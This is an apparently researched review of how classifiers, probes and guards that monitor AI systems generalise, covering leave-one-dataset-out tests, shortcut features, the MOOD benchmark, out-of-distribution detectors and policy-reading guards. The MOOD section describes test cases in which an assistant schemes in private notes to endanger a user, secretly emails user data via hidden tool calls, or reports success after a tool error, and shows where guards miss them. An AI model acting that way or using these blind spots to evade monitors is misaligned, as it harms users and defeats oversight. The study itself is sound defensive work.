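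In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Under LODO, the score for dataset *D*ᵢ is

LODOᵢ = Metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

where *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without *D*ᵢ.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the chance that a random benign prompt outscores a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation AUROC was above 0.99 for all four models, but under LODO it was 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.845 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the two methods.

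Six of the datasets have an official test split, which allows a comparison for each. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy.

| Dataset | Contents | Other items from the dataset in training | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half benign | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
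| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% benign | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Office emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections, 63% benign | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, 70% benign | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

When Enron was left out of the training data, the probe's false-positive rate on it rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Nearly all the remaining emails contain attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat the email format as a sign of malice. A company that used such a probe to screen its staff's email would see many harmless messages flagged.

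The small gaps offer limited reassurance. Deepset's official test set has only 116 items, and the probe's accuracy on it was already mediocre. The two accuracy columns also come from different samples of each dataset, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap. On five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, where knowing a prompt's dataset does not reveal its label, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation. The probes had probably learned cues that hold only within one dataset, such as a particular way of phrasing attacks. Some of the loss may also arise because holding out a dataset can remove the only good examples of a type of attack from the training data.

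Pooling the scores may exaggerate the drop in AUROC. Under LODO, each dataset's scores come from a different classifier, and the pooled figure ranks them all against one another. The scores were not on a common scale, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Computing AUROC within each dataset avoids this problem. On the six mixed datasets, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.655 (chance is 0.5) on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

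A buyer also could not have predicted where the Llama probe would fail. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, it caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results of tool calls, while the same kind of probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

Classifiers that read text have similar trouble. Fomin ran two published prompt-injection detectors on the same benchmark. ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts but caught just 8% of the injections hidden in other text. Deepset's caught nearly all the attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Young (2025) tested ten published guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The guard with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0%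 on published benchmark prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, though the new prompts were also of a different kind.

### Shortcut features inside the probes

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to examine what the probes relied on. This is a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, each meant to stand for one concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, it turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero for a typical token. A classifier trained on these features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% using the raw activations and 5.6% for guessing. A probe can therefore easily use information about a prompt's source if it helps the probe's predictions.

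Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on particular datasets. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* when the probe learns from all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when the probe learns without dataset *D*ᵢ. The coefficient retention of the feature is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ )

If a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets and its lowest weight with one left out is 1.9, its retention is 0.95. If leaving out a single dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, retention is 0.03. A negative value means that the feature counts as evidence for the opposite label when a dataset is left out. Fomin treats features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts.

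By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe (28%) were shortcuts. For Gemma 3 27B, the share was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. Eight of the 14 Llama features were about as active on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so they mainly indicated the source. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin left out Jayavibhav, but a developer who only checked whether features distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones would have kept it.

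However, a feature could have low retention without tracking format. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset, but it also supplies nearly all of the benchmark's password-extraction attacks. A feature that recognised the attacks themselves could therefore lose much of its weight when Mosscap is excluded.

If the identified shortcuts cause the gap, removing them should improve the probe's performance on new datasets. When Fomin removed them for Llama, the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin infers that other features carry much the same information and make up for the missing ones, and therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule out shortcuts in general either, because the 14 removed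 features came from the top 50 out of 131,072, and many weaker ones could together carry the same cues.

### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, using Llama 3.1 8B for six of them and Gemma 3 27B for the other.

| Remedy | Change in the overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the probe's features so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
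| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Giving the categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the identified shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

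None of the methods came close to closing the 8-point gap. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and the method with the second classifier was unstable from run to run, so a better version might do more. Reweighting failed because Mosscap contains no harmless questions to the chatbot with the password, so the instructions predict the label perfectly however the prompts are weighted.

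Fomin attributes the wider failure to an overlap in the activations between information about the source and information about harm. Removing the 16 directions (weighted combinations of activations) that best identify the dataset made the probe worse overall, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average). Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. These directions also contained 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, against 0.4% for random directions, so removing them also removes part of what the probe uses to detect attacks.

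Fomin presents this as consistent with an overlap rather than as proof that the overlap causes the gap. The overlap may also come partly from the benchmark instead of the models. AdvBench consists of harmful requests and Dolly of ordinary instructions, so a classifier trained to identify datasets will use harm as one of its cues. With so many datasets that contain only one class, some overlap was bound to appear however the models represent harm.

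### Shortcuts in the labels of responses and actions

Guards that check responses can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat refusals as safe. Researchers often get the safe answers for training from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse harmful requests, and the unsafe ones from a model without it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how refusals are labelled in two training sets. Of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training set of GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labelled "harmful".

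A refusal usually does make a response harmless, so most of these labels are correct. But a response can open with an apology and still give the dangerous instructions, and these datasets contain almost no such examples, so training on them does little to teach a guard to check what follows the apology. The two counts are not independent, because GR-Train includes training data from WildGuardMix. Feng and colleagues contrast both with Aegis 2.0, which adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses that explain the danger, offer other help or change the subject, as well as plain refusals. This weakens the link between refusals and safe labels, since a safe answer no longer has to look like a refusal, but it does not supply harmful answers that contain one.

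Data on the actions of AI agents also contain shortcuts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, tried to predict the labels in such data with rules too simple to recognise danger. In a sample from LinuxArena, where agents work in live software environments, the average length of an agent's commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUROC of 0.910, because the attacks used shorter commands. In a dataset derived from AgentDojo, where agents handle everyday tasks with tools, the rule gave each action the label its tool most often had in training. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test data covered the same domains, but 0.495 when a whole domain was held out of training. Only 17.3% of the actions use a tool that also appears in another domain, so the training data usually had no labels for the tools used in the held-out domain.

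Such a result shows that a shortcut is available, but a capable guard may not use it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined how a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored LinuxArena runs with commands of similar length. The monitor still separated attacks from honest work with an AUROC of 0.896, while length alone gave 0.607, so the monitor was not just measuring length.

A stronger test changes only the suspected cue and reruns the guard. AgentDojo wraps text planted by an attacker in a distinctive tag. In the dataset derived from it, this tag appears in the history of every unsafe action and about a third of the safe ones. Rewriting the tag lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate by 8.3 percentage points but did not change GPT-5.6 Luna's. Nobody independently checked that the edited cases deserved the same labels, and the new tag marked the text more openly as coming from an untrusted source.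 Even so, the comparison suggests that whether a guard uses a shortcut depends on the guard as well as the data.

### Minimal pairs

If some combinations are missing from the data, one remedy is to write examples of them. A minimal pair is two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of such pairs after finding that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets. On some of those public datasets, a probe came close to its best possible score after 32 training examples.

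Wu and Wei built their dataset by having Claude rewrite each harmful request in a natural style and then write a matching harmless one. For example, a question about which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" became one about "stage money notes". The topic, tone and length stay almost the same, so a classifier can't use them to tell the two requests apart. Words that appeared repeatedly in the harmless requests could still reveal the label, so the procedure tracked them and included them in the harmful requests of later pairs.

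Wu and Wei's main results use test pairs from the same datasets as the training pairs. These results show that the datasets are harder to solve with superficial cues, but not that a probe trained on them does better on other datasets. One model wrote both halves of every pair, so patterns in its writing could become a new shortcut, although a pattern that appears equally in both halves cannot predict the label.

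### Asking the model to classify

Another approach keeps the same training data but changes what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) appends a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to begin its answer by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original prompt as usual, so this adds little computation.

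David and Fomin tested this under LODO with 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. Mean AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B, which had less room for improvement. On Llama, most of the gain came from datasets where the probe had been weak, such as HarmBench, where AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to sort prompts into classes named only "A" and "B" worked nearly as well, so the benefit for ranking seems to come from classifying, whatever the classes are called.

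Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold. The table shows recall on Llama when the probe is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of benign prompts.

| Dataset | No added instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 78% | 37% | 94% |
| SafeGuard | 61% | 29% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 24% | 5% | 45% |
| Mosscap | 5% | 26% | 32% |
| Deepset | 6% | 5% | 31% |
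| Mean of all nine datasets | 31% | 22% | 51% |

Mean recall rose substantially, from 31% to 51%, but the probe still misses about half of the malicious prompts. On Qwen, the instruction reduced recall on Mosscap from 15% to 0.5%, even though the AUROC was still 0.90. David and Fomin describe the gain as an improvement in ranking rather than calibration, and do not claim to have closed the gap between cross-validation and LODO. They tested only single prompts in a chat format, without tool calls or longer conversations.

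### Guards that model the text

LLaDA-Guard, from *Safety Reconstructed*, changes what the classifier learns to predict. An ordinary guard reads a text and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe", so a single telltale phrase may be all it needs. LLaDA-Guard starts from the label and predicts the text. It is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of only the next one. To judge a text, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them, once on the assumption that the text is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. The score is

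*s* = log *p*(text | context, unsafe) − log *p*(text | context, safe)

and the guard flags the text if *s* is above zero. When it judges a response, the user's prompt is the context. Because every word in the text contributes to the score, one alarming phrase should have less influence.

The evidence partly supports this idea. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, LLaDA-Guard correctly passed 87.9%, while WildGuard passed 77.0% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 80.2%. Another test paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. However, the verdicts of NemoGuard and ShieldGemma barely changed. These ordinary guards use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which is a much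 simpler remedy for this weakness.

LLaDA-Guard barely beat WildGuard at a fixed threshold, with an average F1 of 84.9 against 84.8 on six held-out datasets. A more direct test of the method compares restoring the text with having LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly. Restoring the text gave an F1 about 4 points higher on average over five datasets, with gains ranging from 0.2 points on XSTest to 8.8 on BeaverTails. This probably overstates the method's advantage, since the model's training was designed around restoring text. A fairer comparison would use the same base model trained to predict the label.

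A guard that models the whole text can still learn dataset shortcuts. If all the unsafe training examples shared a format, the model would associate that format with unsafe text and give a harmless text in the same format a higher unsafe score. *Safety Reconstructed* warns that the method inherits the coverage, label errors and policy of its training data, which was drawn from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. The evaluation covers mainly English text with two labels. The method also takes more compute, because in its standard setting LLaDA-Guard restores the text three times under each label. This requires six passes through the model, while an ordinary guard typically needs one.

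## Kinds of failure absent from the training data

Leave-one-dataset-out tests mostly show a classifier familiar harms in unfamiliar texts. In use, a module may also meet a kind of failure that was absent from its training data, such as an assistant that lies about what its tools have done. Outsiders seldom know what a released guard was trained on, so they can't easily measure how well it handles such failures. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, gives the share of each language and explains how models wrote the synthetic prompts, but readers cannot tell whether the samples include a given kind of failure. In Young's tests, the 8-billion-parameter version did far worse on new prompts than on published ones. Young suggests that the published prompts may have been in its training data, but an outsider cannot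 confirm this.

Researchers can get round the problem by training a guard themselves and leaving some topics out of its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* compares a guard trained on all of WildGuardMix with one trained after the removal of four topics. F1 rose from 98.7 to 100.0 on violence, stayed at 98.9 on disinformation, and slipped from 89.9 to 88.9 on fraud. Only copyright fell sharply, from 87.3 to 62.2. However, the remaining data still included topics close to some of the removed ones, though none close to copyright violation. For example, WildGuardMix has a separate category for misinformation that causes material harm, from which the guard could learn much the same thing as from the disinformation examples.

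### The MOOD benchmark

Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark released in May 2026, tests guards on failures further from their training data. MOOD trains its own guards on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, with prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming and helpfulness data, then tests them on seven kinds of failure that the set was meant to exclude.

To check whether these kinds of failure had leaked into the training data, the team wrote a description of each kind and had a language model look for matches in the training and test conversations. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set matched their description. In the guards' training data, 7.8% of conversations matched the description of one kind and fewer than 3% matched each of the others. The team attributes most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. The test and training conversations had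 similar ranges of length and reading level, so a guard could not use either to tell them apart.

The main results are for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The team set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar type.

| Kind of failure | Example from the test set | Matches in training data | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
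| Controlling the user | Advises lying and making a scene to return goods without a receipt | 7.8% | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Showers a user with praise for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs | 0.3% | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a request about sabotaging an aircraft, written in a simple cipher | 2.9% | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans in its private notes to steer an angry driver into danger | 0.4% | 37.1% |
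| Hidden tool calls | Emails out a user's data while answering a question about prime numbers | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Reports success after a tool has returned an error | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes a database command that a website's visitors could tamper with | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The guard had a recall of 90.8% on harms like those in its training data, but averaged 31.3% on the seven new kinds. The MOOD paper reports an average of 38.8%, but that figure can be reproduced only by counting the familiar harms as an eighth set, so the averages below are recalculated from the seven new kinds. Of these, the guard did well only on controlling behaviour, which had the most matches in the training data and often takes the form of plainly bad advice.

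The two tool-related sets show how a guard can generalise in the wrong direction. In one conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist and the assistant calls the right tool. The tool returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. The topic is harmless and the tone is friendly, so the only sign of failure is the mismatch between the error and the reply. A guard that has learned to detect dangerous or offensive content will probably treat the absence of such content as evidence of safety.

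The recall figures fit this explanation. The guard flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, but only 0.6% of the missing-tool failures and practically none of the insecure code. It therefore rated these failures as no riskier than safe conversations, and a slightly lower threshold would have helped little. If the online shop's refund tool failed and its assistant told the customer her money was on its way, a guard like this would very likely let the message through.

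On the Liars' Bench benchmark, existing lie detectors also consistently failed on some types of lie, especially those that cannot be identified from the transcript alone (cited in Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

### Flagging what is unfamiliar

MOOD proposes adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much a conversation differs from the training data. The combined system can then flag a conversation for being unusual, even if the guard classifies it as harmless.

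One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The team trained a model to predict each word of the safe conversations in the training set, then used it to score new conversations. A conversation scored higher when the model gave its words a lower probability on average.

The other detector measures distance inside the guard. For each safe training conversation, the team recorded the guard's last-layer activations at the final token. It then fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new conversation with activations *h*, the Mahalanobis distance *d* from the safe ones is given by

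*d*² = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

The Σ⁻¹ term adjusts for how much safe conversations normally vary in each direction. A deviation of 5 units counts for much more in a direction where they typically vary by 1 than in one where they vary by 10.

The team then added the two kinds of score:

*S* = *S*_guard + λ *S*_OOD

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the system flags totals above 5. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 3 and passes. Another with the same guard score but a distance of 90 gets 6, and the system flags it. When the team used both detectors, *S*_OOD was the average of their normalised scores.

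A larger λ gives unfamiliarity more influence. The team chose the largest value that did not lower recall on the familiar harms at a 1% false-positive rate. They did not use the new failures to set λ, which matters because a developer preparing for unforeseen failures has no examples to tune on. The choice of activations was less strict, because the reported comparison of six options uses the seven test sets. The guard's final token did best, and average recall was only 32.1% with the original Gemma model's final-token activations, so the distance detector's figures may be somewhat too high.

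| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall on the seven | Team's published average | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.3% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 39.2% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Using both detectors raised recall from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming. These two sets account for more than two-thirds of the total gain. Recall on the hardest sets barely changed, reaching 0.6% on insecure code and falling from 2.8% to 2.2% on hidden tool calls. Perplexity is suited to detecting sycophancy because flattering words appear throughout the reply. In a tool call, only a few words are unusual, so they have little effect on the average over the conversation.

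The ranking of the combinations is less certain than the gain over the guard alone. The team's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives the Mahalanobis version a recall of 17.4% on missing tools, compared with 2.7% in the original results. The higher figure puts it slightly ahead of the version with both detectors. The gain also depends on the operating point. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detectors raised the published average from 33.7% to at most 36.0%.

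### Unfamiliar but harmless

The last column of the table shows false positives on unfamiliar safe conversations. The MOOD team translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. Adding both detectors to the guard raised the share of these conversations flagged from 0% to 97.8%. The threshold was still set to flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations, so a developer who checked false positives only on familiar data would have had no warning.

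Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data of the Mahalanobis version of the detector reduced the share of Swahili it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, while recall on the seven failures stayed about the same. So few examples can have a large effect because the detector is most sensitive in directions where its training data hardly vary. Suppose it has 10,000 training conversations, and Swahili lies 50 standard deviations from the mean in one such direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance in that direction about sixfold, which cuts the distance from 50 standard deviations to about 20.

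This makes the problem manageable for a developer who knows which new but harmless inputs to expect. But 7.6% is well above the intended 1%, and someone has to notice each new language, format or subject and confirm that it is harmless. The added examples might also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, which can't be checked with the seven test sets.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for OOD detection. Its detector, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, a version of T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe items while catching 95% of harmful ones, against 75.2% for the best competing method. The paper also reports consistent results in more than 14 languages, although T3 was trained only on English.

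However, the safe items in these tests come from the same collections as T3's training data, and the harmful ones come from elsewhere. T3 could therefore do well by recognising where an item came from. The multilingual result has the same weakness, since a detector that flagged everything in a foreign language would also catch the harmful prompts. A fair test of transfer also needs harmless text in those languages, and MOOD's detector failed on such text.

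Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the approach itself is flawed, because a distance detector finds inputs whose features are far from those in the training data, but a new kind of input can produce familiar features. For example, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance then identified dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Li and colleagues also found that the features most useful for detecting one new dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose the right ones in advance.

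The MOOD results are consistent with this objection. In the guard built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in the activations, running from safe to unsafe. The new sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along it too. The MOOD paper suggests that training had erased distinctions the guard did not need. Insecure code lay well off the line, and the paper counts it among the sets where distance helped most, though that is true only in relative terms, since recall rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. Swahili presents a different problem, because the detector correctly identified the text as new, but new text is not necessarily harmful.

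### Whether more varied data would be enough

A developer might prefer to add more kinds of failure to the training data, hoping that a guard trained on enough of them will recognise others. Production guards are already trained on many more kinds than MOOD's guards were. MOOD tested this idea by moving some of its test sets into the training data.

Some of the sets resemble one another, so a gain from adding one may show only that it is similar to the test set. For example, adding the hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, the team compared two arrangements for each test set. In the "union" arrangement, six guards each train on the original data plus one of the other six sets, and a conversation counts as caught if any of the six guards flags it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, a single guard trains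 on the original data plus all six sets. A similar set helps both arrangements, so if the single guard catches more, it has learned something from the combination that the six guards did not learn from the sets separately.

| Held-out failure (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
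| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls. On the other five sets, the single guard and the union performed similarly, or the union did better. The team tested six base models, and only results on scheming improved on all of them. With the largest Qwen model, recall on missing tools was 27.8% for the union and 7.3% for the single guard. The team concludes that varied data helps with some new failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

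The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each guard in the union may wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so the six together may wrongly flag up to 6%, and a system that flags more tends to catch more. The benefit of variety may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

A developer choosing between remedies will also care about the total gain over the original guard, whatever its source. The all-but-one guards averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the guard with both OOD detectors. Some of that advantage comes from training on similar sets, but real failures may also resemble ones the developer has already collected. The gain can still be small, since adding six kinds of failure to the training data raised recall on insecure code by less than 2 points.

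### Larger guards and groups of guards

Within each model family, larger guards had higher average recall on the seven failures. It was 21.4%, 31.3% and 32.9% for Gemma guards with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and 21.5%, 24.0% and 28.5% for Qwen2.5 guards with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion. On insecure code, however, all six guards had a recall of 0.0%.

OOD detection gave a similar improvement with less compute. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen guard reached 29.9%, slightly more than the guard about 20 times its size reached without them. The detectors added 6.0 to 8.5 points on five of the six guards but only 0.4 on the largest Gemma guard. The MOOD paper suggests that its training settings may not have suited that model.

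Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes that detect lies in four large language models. On types of lie left out of training, larger probes still did better than smaller ones. Giving a probe access to more of the model's layers did not always help.

Using several guards of the same kind was less useful. MOOD trained five and took the highest score, hoping that at least one would react to a strange conversation. Average recall fell from 31.3% to 29.5% with Gemma 2 9B and rose from 24.0% to 25.8% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Extra guards help only if they miss different cases, but these five gave nearly the same scores, as one might expect of guards with the same base model and training data.

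These figures don't estimate how a production guard would perform, because its training data may well include insecure code or false reports about tools, and it would then do far better on them than MOOD's guards did. The size trend may not carry over either, because MOOD kept the training data the same while varying the size, and companies do not. Across the 14 released guards that Harsh and colleagues tested, which ranged from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, the correlation between size (on a logarithmic scale) and recall was 0.21, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.48). Those guards also differ in their policies and thresholds, so the result doesn't contradict MOOD's, but a buyer cannot assume that the larger of two released guards will do better on a new kind of failure.

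## New policies and specialist domains

A safety module can also fail on texts exactly like those it learned from when the rules change. For example, an assistant for clinicians should answer the question "How much paracetamol can a 20-kilogram child have in a day?", but the operator of a children's game may want its chatbot to decline and tell the player to ask an adult.

A fixed classifier receives only the text and gives it one label, so it must be wrong on one of the two services. If both services receive the same texts and their policies disagree on a share *d* of them, then

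error rate under policy A + error rate under policy B ≥ *d*

If two policies disagree on 10% of texts, a classifier that gives each text a single label can't have an error rate below 5% on both. More training data would not change this, since the correct label for each disputed text depends on the policy.

Giving each service its own threshold helps only if one policy is a stricter version of the other. Another message might ask for invented blood test results for a Mr Grey. In the game this is harmless role-play, but in the clinic it could falsify a patient's record. The clinic needs this message to score higher than the dosage question, and the game needs it to score lower. A fixed classifier ranks the two messages in the same order for both services, so either each service needs its own classifier or a shared classifier must take the policy as input.

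### Putting the policy in the prompt

A policy-reading guard receives the rules along with the text it checks. Its prompt typically contains an instruction to act as a moderator, a numbered list of rules, the conversation, and an answer format, such as "unsafe, policy 4". The operator can change the policy by editing the list, without changing the model.

One such guard is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), operators supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version was only 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.

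Llama Guard also takes a list of categories in its prompt, but it may not follow a new list. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that because earlier guards, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, were trained on a mostly fixed set of policies, they overfit those policies and are too cautious under unfamiliar ones.

### Deleting the rule that matters

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested directly whether guards use the rules they receive. They took unsafe examples and deleted only the rule that each one violated, which changed the correct verdict to "safe".

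DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and the version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. The 64% figure may overstate Qwen3-4B's performance, because the model had an F1 of only 27% with the full policy and may call many things safe whatever the rules. The reasoning version is a fairer comparison because its F1 with the full policy was 55%, close to DynaGuard's 57%.

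DynaGuard's output still depended on having a list of rules. When Li and colleagues deleted every rule, all three models called nearly everything safe and their F1 fell below 6%. The presence of a list seems to prompt DynaGuard to flag content, but its decisions then seem to depend partly on a built-in standard of harm. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% but barely changed the reasoning model's. However, the reasoning model took over 8 seconds per item on average, compared with 1.3 for DynaGuard.

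### Training on altered policies

A guard trained on only one policy can memorise the labels and ignore the rules. The remedy is to vary the policy during training so that the same text has different correct labels under different policies. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* describes a way to do this without human annotators.

The procedure starts with an exchange whose violated categories, *P*_rel, are already known. It randomly drops some categories from the policy, and may then insert a new category *p*⁺ that the exchange violates, a new category *p*⁻ that it does not, or both. The result is an altered policy *P*′, and the new label follows from a rule:

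label = unsafe if (*P*_rel ∪ {*p*⁺}) ∩ *P*′ is not empty, and safe otherwise

Suppose an exchange explains how to forge a receipt, and the policy covers violence, fraud and sexual content. If the procedure drops fraud from the policy, the label becomes "safe". If it then adds a category for advice on returning goods to shops, the label becomes "unsafe" again. Adding a category for political campaigning instead leaves the label "safe". A guard that judges the exchange without reading the policy cannot label all these versions correctly.

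*CoPE* (2025) uses the same principle with whole policies that contradict each other, and requires those policies to be precise. A guard can apply a vague rule against "offensive content" by drawing on general cultural associations, but it has to read the policy to apply a rule with an unusual definition of violence and a specific list of protected groups. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images, with 1,908 groups that each pair one image with a policy that should block it and one that should allow it. *AdaGuard* (2026) also does the reverse, keeping the policy fixed and changing a fact in the record, such as whether the user had authorisation.

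The evidence that such training carries over to new policies is mixed. *UniGuard* added policies from PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of rule violations by web agents, to its guard's training data. The guard's score on that benchmark's test set rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other benchmarks rose only slightly.

Li and colleagues trained a guard, LPG-4B, on examples that each had a different list of rules. It reached 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, a benchmark described below, against 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but LPG-4B had trained on other items from GuardSet-X. On PolicyGuardBench, which it had not trained on, its F1 was 77.9%, hardly better than the 77.0% of the smaller DynaGuard or the 77.6% of GuardReasoner-8B, which Li and colleagues class as a fixed-policy guard. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, reached 87.8%.

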